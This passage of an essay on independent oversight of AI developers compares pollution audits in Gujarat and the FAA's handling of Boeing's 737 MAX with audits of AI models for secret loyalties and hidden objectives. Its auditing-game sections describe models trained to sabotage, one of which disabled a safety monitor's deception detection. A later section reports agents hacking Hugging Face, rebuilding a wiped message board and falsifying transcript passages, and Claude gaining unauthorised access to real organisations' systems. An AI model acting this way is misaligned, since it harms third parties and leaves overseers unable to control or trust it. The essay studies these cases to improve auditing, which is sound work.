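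Ten years later India extended random assignment to the whole country. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued on 29 August 2025, leave audit fees to later guidelines. They forbid auditors to have financial ties to the company and give them the right to enter premises and take samples when a government body has assigned the audit. An auditor who discloses confidential information without permission commits misconduct. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report is final. This limits the harm a corrupt auditor can do but gives little protection if the official is corrupt. Anyone writing payment rules for AI auditors, or licensing firms to verify AI systems, will face the same choices.

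Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and each visit took about a day. Examining a frontier model requires rare skills and knowledge of the developer's systems, which an auditor can't acquire in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI, as long as the developer can't end the assignment early.

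### Letting inspectors choose where to look

The same researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat, this time of the board's own inspectors. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 of 960 plants received enough extra inspections to reach the legal minimum, which more than doubled the number of visits. The researchers scheduled the extra visits at random, so officials could not decide which plants got them.

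Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that the extra visits raised compliance only slightly, and that the random visits uncovered fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen. Officials were already concentrating on the plants they suspected. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using a model based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the board had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that it could have chosen even better with better information.

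The two trials seem to give opposite results about randomness because it stopped plants from picking their own auditors in the audit trial, but stopped officials from following their suspicions in the inspection trial. An AI developer should therefore have no say in who audits it, and the auditor should be free to decide what to examine. If the auditor used a fixed checklist, a chief executive with something to hide could prepare for it.

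A corrupt inspector can use discretion to leave a friend alone or to harass an enemy. The officials in Gujarat seem to have used it mainly to pursue the worst polluters, but they regulated small and medium-sized plants that had little political power.

### How rewards for catching violations can backfire

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to show how paying auditors for each violation they catch can fail to make them work hard. In this kind of model, players try things, watch how others are doing, and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating the best strategy in advance.

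An auditor in the model can be good or poor. Being good costs 1 more than being poor. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a poor one never does. AI companies can tell which kind of auditor they face, but the government can't. A company may be safe always, never, or only when it faces a good auditor. An unsafe company develops its AI faster, but has to slow down if it gets caught.

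Bova compares two ways for the government to spend 1.2 per company. Under the first it pays only for catches. Under the second it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it later finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Companies in the model compete in pairs, so when both are unsafe a good auditor keeps the money only by catching both, which has a probability of 0.36. Bova's formulas then give the following earnings:

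| Companies' behaviour | Good auditor, paid for catches | Poor auditor, paid for catches | Good auditor, pay taken back for misses | Poor auditor, pay taken back for misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. A good auditor deters these companies from being unsafe, so it catches nothing and earns no reward. Poor auditors earn more, others copy them, and the companies become unsafe again. A bigger reward doesn't help, because good auditors still never earn it. If the government instead pays every auditor and takes the money back from those that miss an unsafe company, a good auditor earns 0.2 for keeping companies safe and a poor one ends up with nothing.

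Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem differently, by rewarding accuracy. Auditors earned as much for correctly reporting that a plant was clean as for correctly reporting that it was dirty.

Bova studies companies that cut corners to win a race, and its result is weaker against deliberate abuse. Some executives would plant a secret loyalty however good the auditor was, which puts them in the middle row. At a reward of 1.2, neither scheme makes good auditing profitable in that row. Paying auditors for catches starts to work once the reward exceeds about 1.7 (1 divided by 0.6). The other scheme, which works better against opportunists, needs a reward of about 2.8 (1 divided by 0.36).

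Taking money back also requires the government to discover what the auditor missed. Bova accepts this and argues that the government must keep its own capacity to monitor AI companies. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked for what the auditors missed. The model also assumes a government strong enough to force every company to accept an auditor. Its benefits shrink when the market has only about ten companies, and fewer than that build frontier models today.

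### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it has too few engineers to check every component. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and tests on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected these employees itself. They reported to Boeing managers, and Boeing paid their salaries.

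The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

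*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from the FAA. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but none told it. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful without informing the FAA officials responsible for pilot training, who had agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial motive, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required simulator training.

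The authorised employees were in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who replied perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA was also at fault. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the investigators found signs of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it is supposed to check. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on design problems. In its summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" along with Boeing's engineers and managers. Only the committee's Democratic majority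 produced the report, but Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

### The last regulator to act

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

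The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded the MAX the next day, before any other country, and Indonesia soon followed. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March, when the FAA's acting head still said there was no basis for a grounding. Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested a similarity between the two flights. The United States grounded it a few hours later.

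The FAA had the most information about the aircraft and the clearest legal power to ground it, but it was among the last regulators to do so. The others knew much less about MCAS, but two crashes of a new model within five months were enough for them to act. They did not depend on Boeing, and they had not approved the original design on their own authority. Most had largely relied on the FAA's certification, so they had missed the same flaw before the crashes. Their independence became useful only after the crashes gave them evidence they could see for themselves.

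An independent regulator can also have motives other than safety. China did not let the MAX fly again until 2023, years after the FAA had cleared it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. China also placed no major order with Boeing between 2017 and 2026. Trade disputes with the United States may explain part of this, in which case China was also using its safety authority as a bargaining tool.

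An AI developer that sells its models in many countries would also face several regulators. Each could block sales in its own country, which would cost the developer money. But a foreign regulator can't stop a developer from using a model internally, and internal use is the greater concern for abuse of power.

### Reform and the production cap

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Managers who interfere with the authorised employees face civil penalties. But the manufacturer still pays those employees, and by Madison's reasoning, who pays them matters more to their independence than who appoints them.

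On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The fault was in manufacturing, whereas the 2020 law had dealt mainly with design. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

Boeing could raise 737 MAX output to 42 a month from October 2025. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* describes the production cap as lifted in 2025, while The Spokesman-Review still called 42 a cap in May 2026. That month, the FAA supported an increase to 47 after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Reaching a steady 47 has taken longer than planned because wing production has lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. By July, Boeing was studying further increases,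 Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) reported in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*. Its next goal is 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

The cap had practical advantages over a grounding. Anyone can count aircraft, so Boeing could not easily cheat. Boeing lost revenue every month that it failed to satisfy the inspectors, while airlines could keep flying the planes they had. That made the cap easier for the FAA to impose and maintain. Boeing has a backlog of more than 6,200 aircraft, so a regulator that could only shut the factory would probably hesitate for a long time.

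A regulator could restrain an AI developer in a similar way, by limiting how much compute it may use for new models until it passes an audit. This would help against dangers that grow with the scale of development. It would help less against a secretly loyal model that is already in use, since one such model in the right place may be enough to do harm.

### What does not carry over to AI

Gujarat's reform depended on pollution being measurable. An engineering college could sample the same chimney as an auditor, and the government could pay the auditor according to how closely the two readings matched. No instrument measures whether an AI model has a secret loyalty, so if two auditors test a model and find none, they may both be right or may both have missed it.

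Experts understood how the 737 MAX worked. Engineers could explain exactly how a faulty sensor had led MCAS to force the nose down, and some FAA specialists had raised concerns about other parts of the design before managers overruled them. A more independent FAA could have listened to those specialists, but an independent AI regulator would still have to assess models whose inner workings even their developers only partly understand.

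Aviation regulators also had time to learn from failure. After the fatal crashes, the FAA grounded the fleet, Boeing rewrote the software, and the aircraft returned to service in late 2020. Regulators can't count on a second chance if an executive uses AI to take control of the government, because the people who would investigate may no longer be free to do so. Bova's better payment scheme has the same weakness, since it relies on the government still being able to take its money back.

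The balance of power also differs. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's board had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants in it. Each plant had less than about $2 million in capital and could do little to resist. Boeing had far more influence over its regulator, and a dominant AI developer whose models run much of the economy or the armed forces could have more than Boeing. The plant owners and Boeing's managers wanted to save money, not to escape the state's authority altogether, so a moderate penalty could change their minds.

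Of these differences, the lack of a reliable measurement is the easiest for researchers to address. They can train a model to have a secret loyalty, give the model to auditors who don't know what the loyalty is, and see whether the auditors find it.

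## Testing whether an AI model secretly serves its maker

Researchers have run tests of this kind, called auditing games, since 2025. The games are practice for alignment audits, which are investigations into whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing goals it shouldn't have.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compare a model with a hidden objective to a corporate spy who does the job well while pursuing a private agenda. Checking the spy's work won't expose him, because the work is good. An ordinary fault, such as writing broken code, is easier to find because users complain and the developer's engineers look for the cause. A model with a secret loyalty may serve nearly everyone well and favour one person only when it matters to that person. If the developer planted the loyalty, it also knows the tests and keeps the training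 records.

Auditors with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets them examine its training data or its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, started with a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train such models using a reward model, an AI system that imitates how human judges score answers. The team invented 52 errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and taught Haiku that reward models make them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The finished model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones that it read about during a conversation. It had therefore acquired a general objective to do whatever reward models score highly, even if users would not want it. It generally did not admit to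 this objective when asked.

Four teams then had up to three days to investigate. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors and identify more than 90 per cent of them.

| Team | Access | Outcome | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 11 | 31 |
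| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Failed | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The key discovery was a set of invented documents that had taught the model about the errors. They made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main body of training data that the first three teams received. Team 1, a single researcher, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. When the researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors", a feature for errors in reward models became active, and this led the researcher to the documents.

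Team 3 never used the weights. Its members made the model begin its answers as if writing private notes, and some of these answers mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. They were about to search the training data for those words when they found the documents through another clue, a fictional person's name that kept turning up.

Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, worked longer than the other three teams combined but identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. Without the training data, they could not rule out simpler explanations, such as someone having trained each odd habit into the model directly. The model would describe the fictional Oxford study and list all 52 errors if asked about it, but Team 4 did not know about the study.

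Access to the training data mattered more in this game than access to the model's weights. Team 3 succeeded with data and queries, and Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the data by meaning could have replaced Team 1's method. The data was unusually helpful, though, because the documents stated the secret outright. A chief executive who had planted a loyalty would remove such documents before handing over the data. The times in the table are also weak evidence about which tools are best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

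### AuditBench

Human auditors can search a model for a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. In February 2026 they released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. One is a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests the model subtly favours in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The models rarely disclose their hidden behaviours.

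The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times on each model with each set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool had another AI system write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text rather than as conversation. This is a black-box method, but it needs more control over the input than a chat window gives.

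Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did worse. On one of the easier groups of models, five such tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on the hardest group they reduced it by 3.8 percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

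These results seem to favour black-box auditing, whereas the 2025 game favoured wider access. But the agent in AuditBench never saw any training data, which had helped the human teams most. It also used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have models continue plain text without another AI's help, it never tried this. A better white-box tool has since narrowed the difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83 to 91 per cent on two of the easier groups, against 42 to 44 per cent without the tool. The best black-box tool in AuditBench had reached 83 to 87 per cent on the same groups.

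Queries also work best on models that readily disclose what was planted in them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent that looked for planted biases about race, gender and age in medical models. Its success with queries correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily each model disclosed its bias. Anyone planting a loyalty would want a model that doesn't disclose it. Auditors limited to queries have already failed to detect secret loyalties in small demonstration models, according to Kwon and colleagues (2026) in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

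### Anthropic's test of its own audit

Anthropic audits its models before release, and in January 2026 it published a test of whether the audit works. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and added two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent put the models through about 700 test scenarios. A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to work out which models were which.

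The researcher got all five right, with more than 97 per cent confidence about each saboteur. In one incriminating conversation, a user asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, and the model stopped the crashes by disabling the monitor's ability to detect deception.

The automated agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations.

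Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The test therefore shows that the audit can catch a model that does little to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues expect models to be much harder to catch if they only make what look like honest mistakes, or if they recognise when they are being tested.

Anthropic was also the victim of the sabotage, so everyone involved wanted to find it. If a model were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the auditor would be working for the person responsible. A competent auditor might still find the loyalty, but would then have to report it to the chief executive or go outside the company.

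### The model that looked up its owner's opinions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, and within days users noticed that it sometimes checked Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. The question didn't mention Musk, but the model searched the social network X for his posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments instead. In another user's test, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok remarked that a candidate for mayor of New York had proposals that might conflict with Musk's vision.

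Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. He guessed that the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who owned xAI. On 15 July xAI gave a similar explanation: Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it had looked for what xAI or Musk thought. The company added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis", not the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had also promised to fix the underlying model. xAI had published no system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing, so outsiders could do little to check its explanation.

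The explanation is plausible, though. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favour whichever company they are told made them, even a fictitious one. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if somebody caused it intentionally, and nobody has shown that here. Users caught Grok because it displayed its searches. Without those, they would have had only a one-word answer as evidence.

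xAI has influenced Grok's politics deliberately in other ways. The New York Times reconstructed earlier versions of the system prompt and put 41 political questions to Grok under each. By 11 July 2025, changes to the prompt had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Some of the changes followed complaints by Musk. A version for businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

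An audit of Grok's weights alone would have missed this, and an audit from June would have been out of date by July. Outsiders may also be unable to read the instructions. When researchers tested Grok 4.7 in 2026, every request carried about 1,240 additional tokens (small units of text) that they could not see or remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.

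### Favouritism that only statistics reveal

Other models favour their makers too slightly for anyone to notice in a single conversation. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They corrected for some companies having worse scandals and some models being more lenient in general, then measured how much each company's models favoured their maker, on a scale from 0 (impartial) to 1 (complete favouritism). xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such bias.

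In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested AI models with pairs of questions that differ in one detail. Claude Opus 4.8 rated a collapse of the AI boom less likely when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose the influence. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

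Both teams needed only to query the model, because they had already guessed whom it might favour. An auditor can test for loyalty to a chief executive in the same way, by asking the model for a legal opinion or a security review and changing only the name of the person who benefits. Kwon and colleagues likewise think defenders can make use of the fact that each secret loyalty serves a particular person or group.

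The method won't find a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances the auditor hasn't thought of, and it can't distinguish a deliberate bias from an accidental one. Finke and Casper could not say why the bias exists. They also found that the newest models were the least biased at each of the four companies where they detected favouritism. This could be real progress or a sign that newer models recognise when they are being tested.

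### What auditors would need

Most outside auditors can only query a model, according to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman. Queries are enough to find a bias that shows up often and has an obvious beneficiary. For finding a well-hidden loyalty, the evidence supports giving auditors the training data as well. The case for also giving them the weights is weaker so far, because tools for reading weights have had mixed results, but auditors can't improve those tools on frontier models without access. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) go further, calling black-box testing, which relies on queries alone, inadequate for national security. They recommend both examining the weights and auditing the training data.

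Auditors also need to know that they have the right model and the right data. Banerjee and Aarne propose taking a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and checking regularly that the model in use still matches it. They also want tamper-proof records of the training data, and several people to approve each release. The Grok case shows that the checks should cover the system prompt too. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly worried about foreign spies and disloyal employees, whom the company's management also wants to stop. But a chief executive can choose who signs the approvals and who keeps the records. To guard against abuse by the chief executive, an outsider would have to hold the fingerprint and give at least one of the approvals for each release.

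A government agency could run these tests, but Dillingham and colleagues point out that every body now able to evaluate models for the US government belongs to the executive branch. That branch has good reason to look for loyalties to a company but little reason to look for loyalties to the president. The researchers propose a technical team that answers to Congress.

### The copy without restrictions

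Even a perfect audit of a model would leave open one of Forethought's three routes to power, exclusive access. An executive with exclusive access needs only a model that obeys orders the public version would refuse, not one with a hidden goal.

Sheshadri and colleagues used one such version, a "helpful-only" Claude without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, to produce training examples for AuditBench. Researchers have legitimate uses for these models. An auditor who examined one would find no secret loyalty, because it openly follows the instructions of whoever is using it. The auditor could establish what the model can do, but not whether an executive had used it to plan an attack on a rival's network.

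To find that out, an auditor would need records of who used which model, for what purpose and with how much compute. The company keeps those records, and an outsider needs a legal right to insist on seeing them.

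## Laws and pledges that bring outside auditors into AI companies

Few outsiders have a legal right to see a frontier developer's internal records. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that move towards such a right, and since September 2026 the largest American developers have promised to give outsiders access voluntarily.

### Three state laws and an accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require an outside audit. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check what they disclose.

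New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. SB 315 also sets rules on access and on keeping and publishing the audit results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

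The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks for more than California does, but nobody can enforce it. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
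3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that management fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding. The National Law Review points out that it creates no penalties and no supervising agency. The accord also leaves open which auditors count as independent, what they must test and whether anyone outside the company will read the report.

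| | Outside audit | Who learns of problems | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Not required | The state, within 15 days of a critical incident | Fines for breaking the law |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Not required | The state, within 72 hours of a critical incident | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Every year from 2028 | The public, under rules on publishing audit results | A company that skips its audit breaks the law |
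| White House accord | Promised, on terms the company negotiates | A committee of the company's board | Nothing in law |

States have also begun to regulate the auditors. California's AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts AI audits to join a state register, and SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing scheme. These measures should keep out incompetent auditors, but official certification did not stop pollution auditors in Gujarat from misreporting, because the plants they audited could choose and pay them.

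### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a few weeks of questioning a model to years of inspecting a company's data centres. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit, so that readers know how far to trust each one. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit if audits became common, but they openly say what each level would miss. They made the estimates below in January 2026 and call the costs very uncertain.

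| Level | What auditors get | What could still escape them | When feasible | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; internal records, samples of training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
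| 3. High | Years; model weights, training data and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

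When Brundage and colleagues gave dates for the top two levels, they assumed that large investments in the necessary technology would begin soon. They recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2, in the near term, for those with the most advanced models.

Auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not deceiving them. This is reasonable when they are looking for carelessness, but a chief executive who has planted a secret loyalty is certain to deceive them. Even at level 3, someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would not rely on the result when the stakes are very high. So the audits that developers can undergo now are poorly suited to detecting deliberate abuse, although an auditor might still find it by luck.

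Qualified auditors are harder to find than the money to pay them. Several million dollars a year for audits is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, but many of the people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors' independence. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people should have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. An audit firm should not depend on one client for much of its income. Financial auditors often see a risk to independence when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, but the limit for AI auditors may have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory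 body could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

They also say that an auditor's pay must not depend on the findings, and that at level 3 someone other than the company must pay. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on new ways of paying auditors. In September, Anthropic still described the funding of independent evaluation as unsettled.

They also propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion and report it. This needs no new institution, and customers and regulators could then respond to the refusal itself.

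### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors access because it could expose trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model's internal activity each network could see, how many of the model's responses it had to work with, and the network's size, which was their measure of compute.

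One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries helped most, because the model's outputs contain the answer. With a reasonably large auditing network, extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internal activity reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's response with its response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, seeing the last internal layer added 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. After about 100 queries per model, further queries helped little.

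The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models, and here a little access went a long way:

- 3,000 transcripts with no view of the model's internal activity scored 0.90.
- 100 transcripts with one internal layer scored 0.92.
- 3,000 transcripts with one internal layer scored 0.98.

Further layers added 0.01 or less each. With 3,000 transcripts, making the auditing network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

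Developers and auditors can use these results to negotiate access. A company that won't hand over all its weights might agree to reveal one layer, which could be enough for some purposes. But the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Someone looking for a secret loyalty rarely has examples of it to train a detector on, so the lower figure is the better guide to performance in that case. The dishonest-developer task most closely resembles deliberate abuse, but its models were tiny classifiers with five inputs. Goyal and colleagues also did not include access to training data, which helped the human teams most in the 2025 auditing game.

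### What inspection missed at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face tested OpenAI's own inspection before any outsider became involved. Its engineers noticed the traffic in May but needed an audit in July to understand it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

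The engineers were this slow even though they had more access than any outside auditor is likely to get. The problem also returned after it was found. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, and the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting.

OpenAI's public disclosure of the incident did some good. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, which it might not have done otherwise, and eventually found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

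OpenAI then invited an outside inquiry from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. So the researchers could describe what the agents did in July but not investigate why the company had missed the signs in May.

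The researchers also had too much to read. They received about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents under investigation had falsified. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only for their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers could not query the main model involved. The work used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, about what Brundage and colleagues expected an entire level 1 audit to cost.

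OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those the report noted, and it praised the company's openness. But METR also acknowledged that, while drafting, it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. Gujarat's reformers dealt with a similar pressure by controlling who hired and paid the auditors. METR had taken no payment from OpenAI, but an evaluator that works for free still depends on the company for future access.

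No law required OpenAI to accept even this much. The incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. A LessWrong commenter on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. The commenter wanted companies to grant it voluntarily, or Congress to consider requiring it for serious incidents.

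### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman soon committed OpenAI to giving evaluators the same access.

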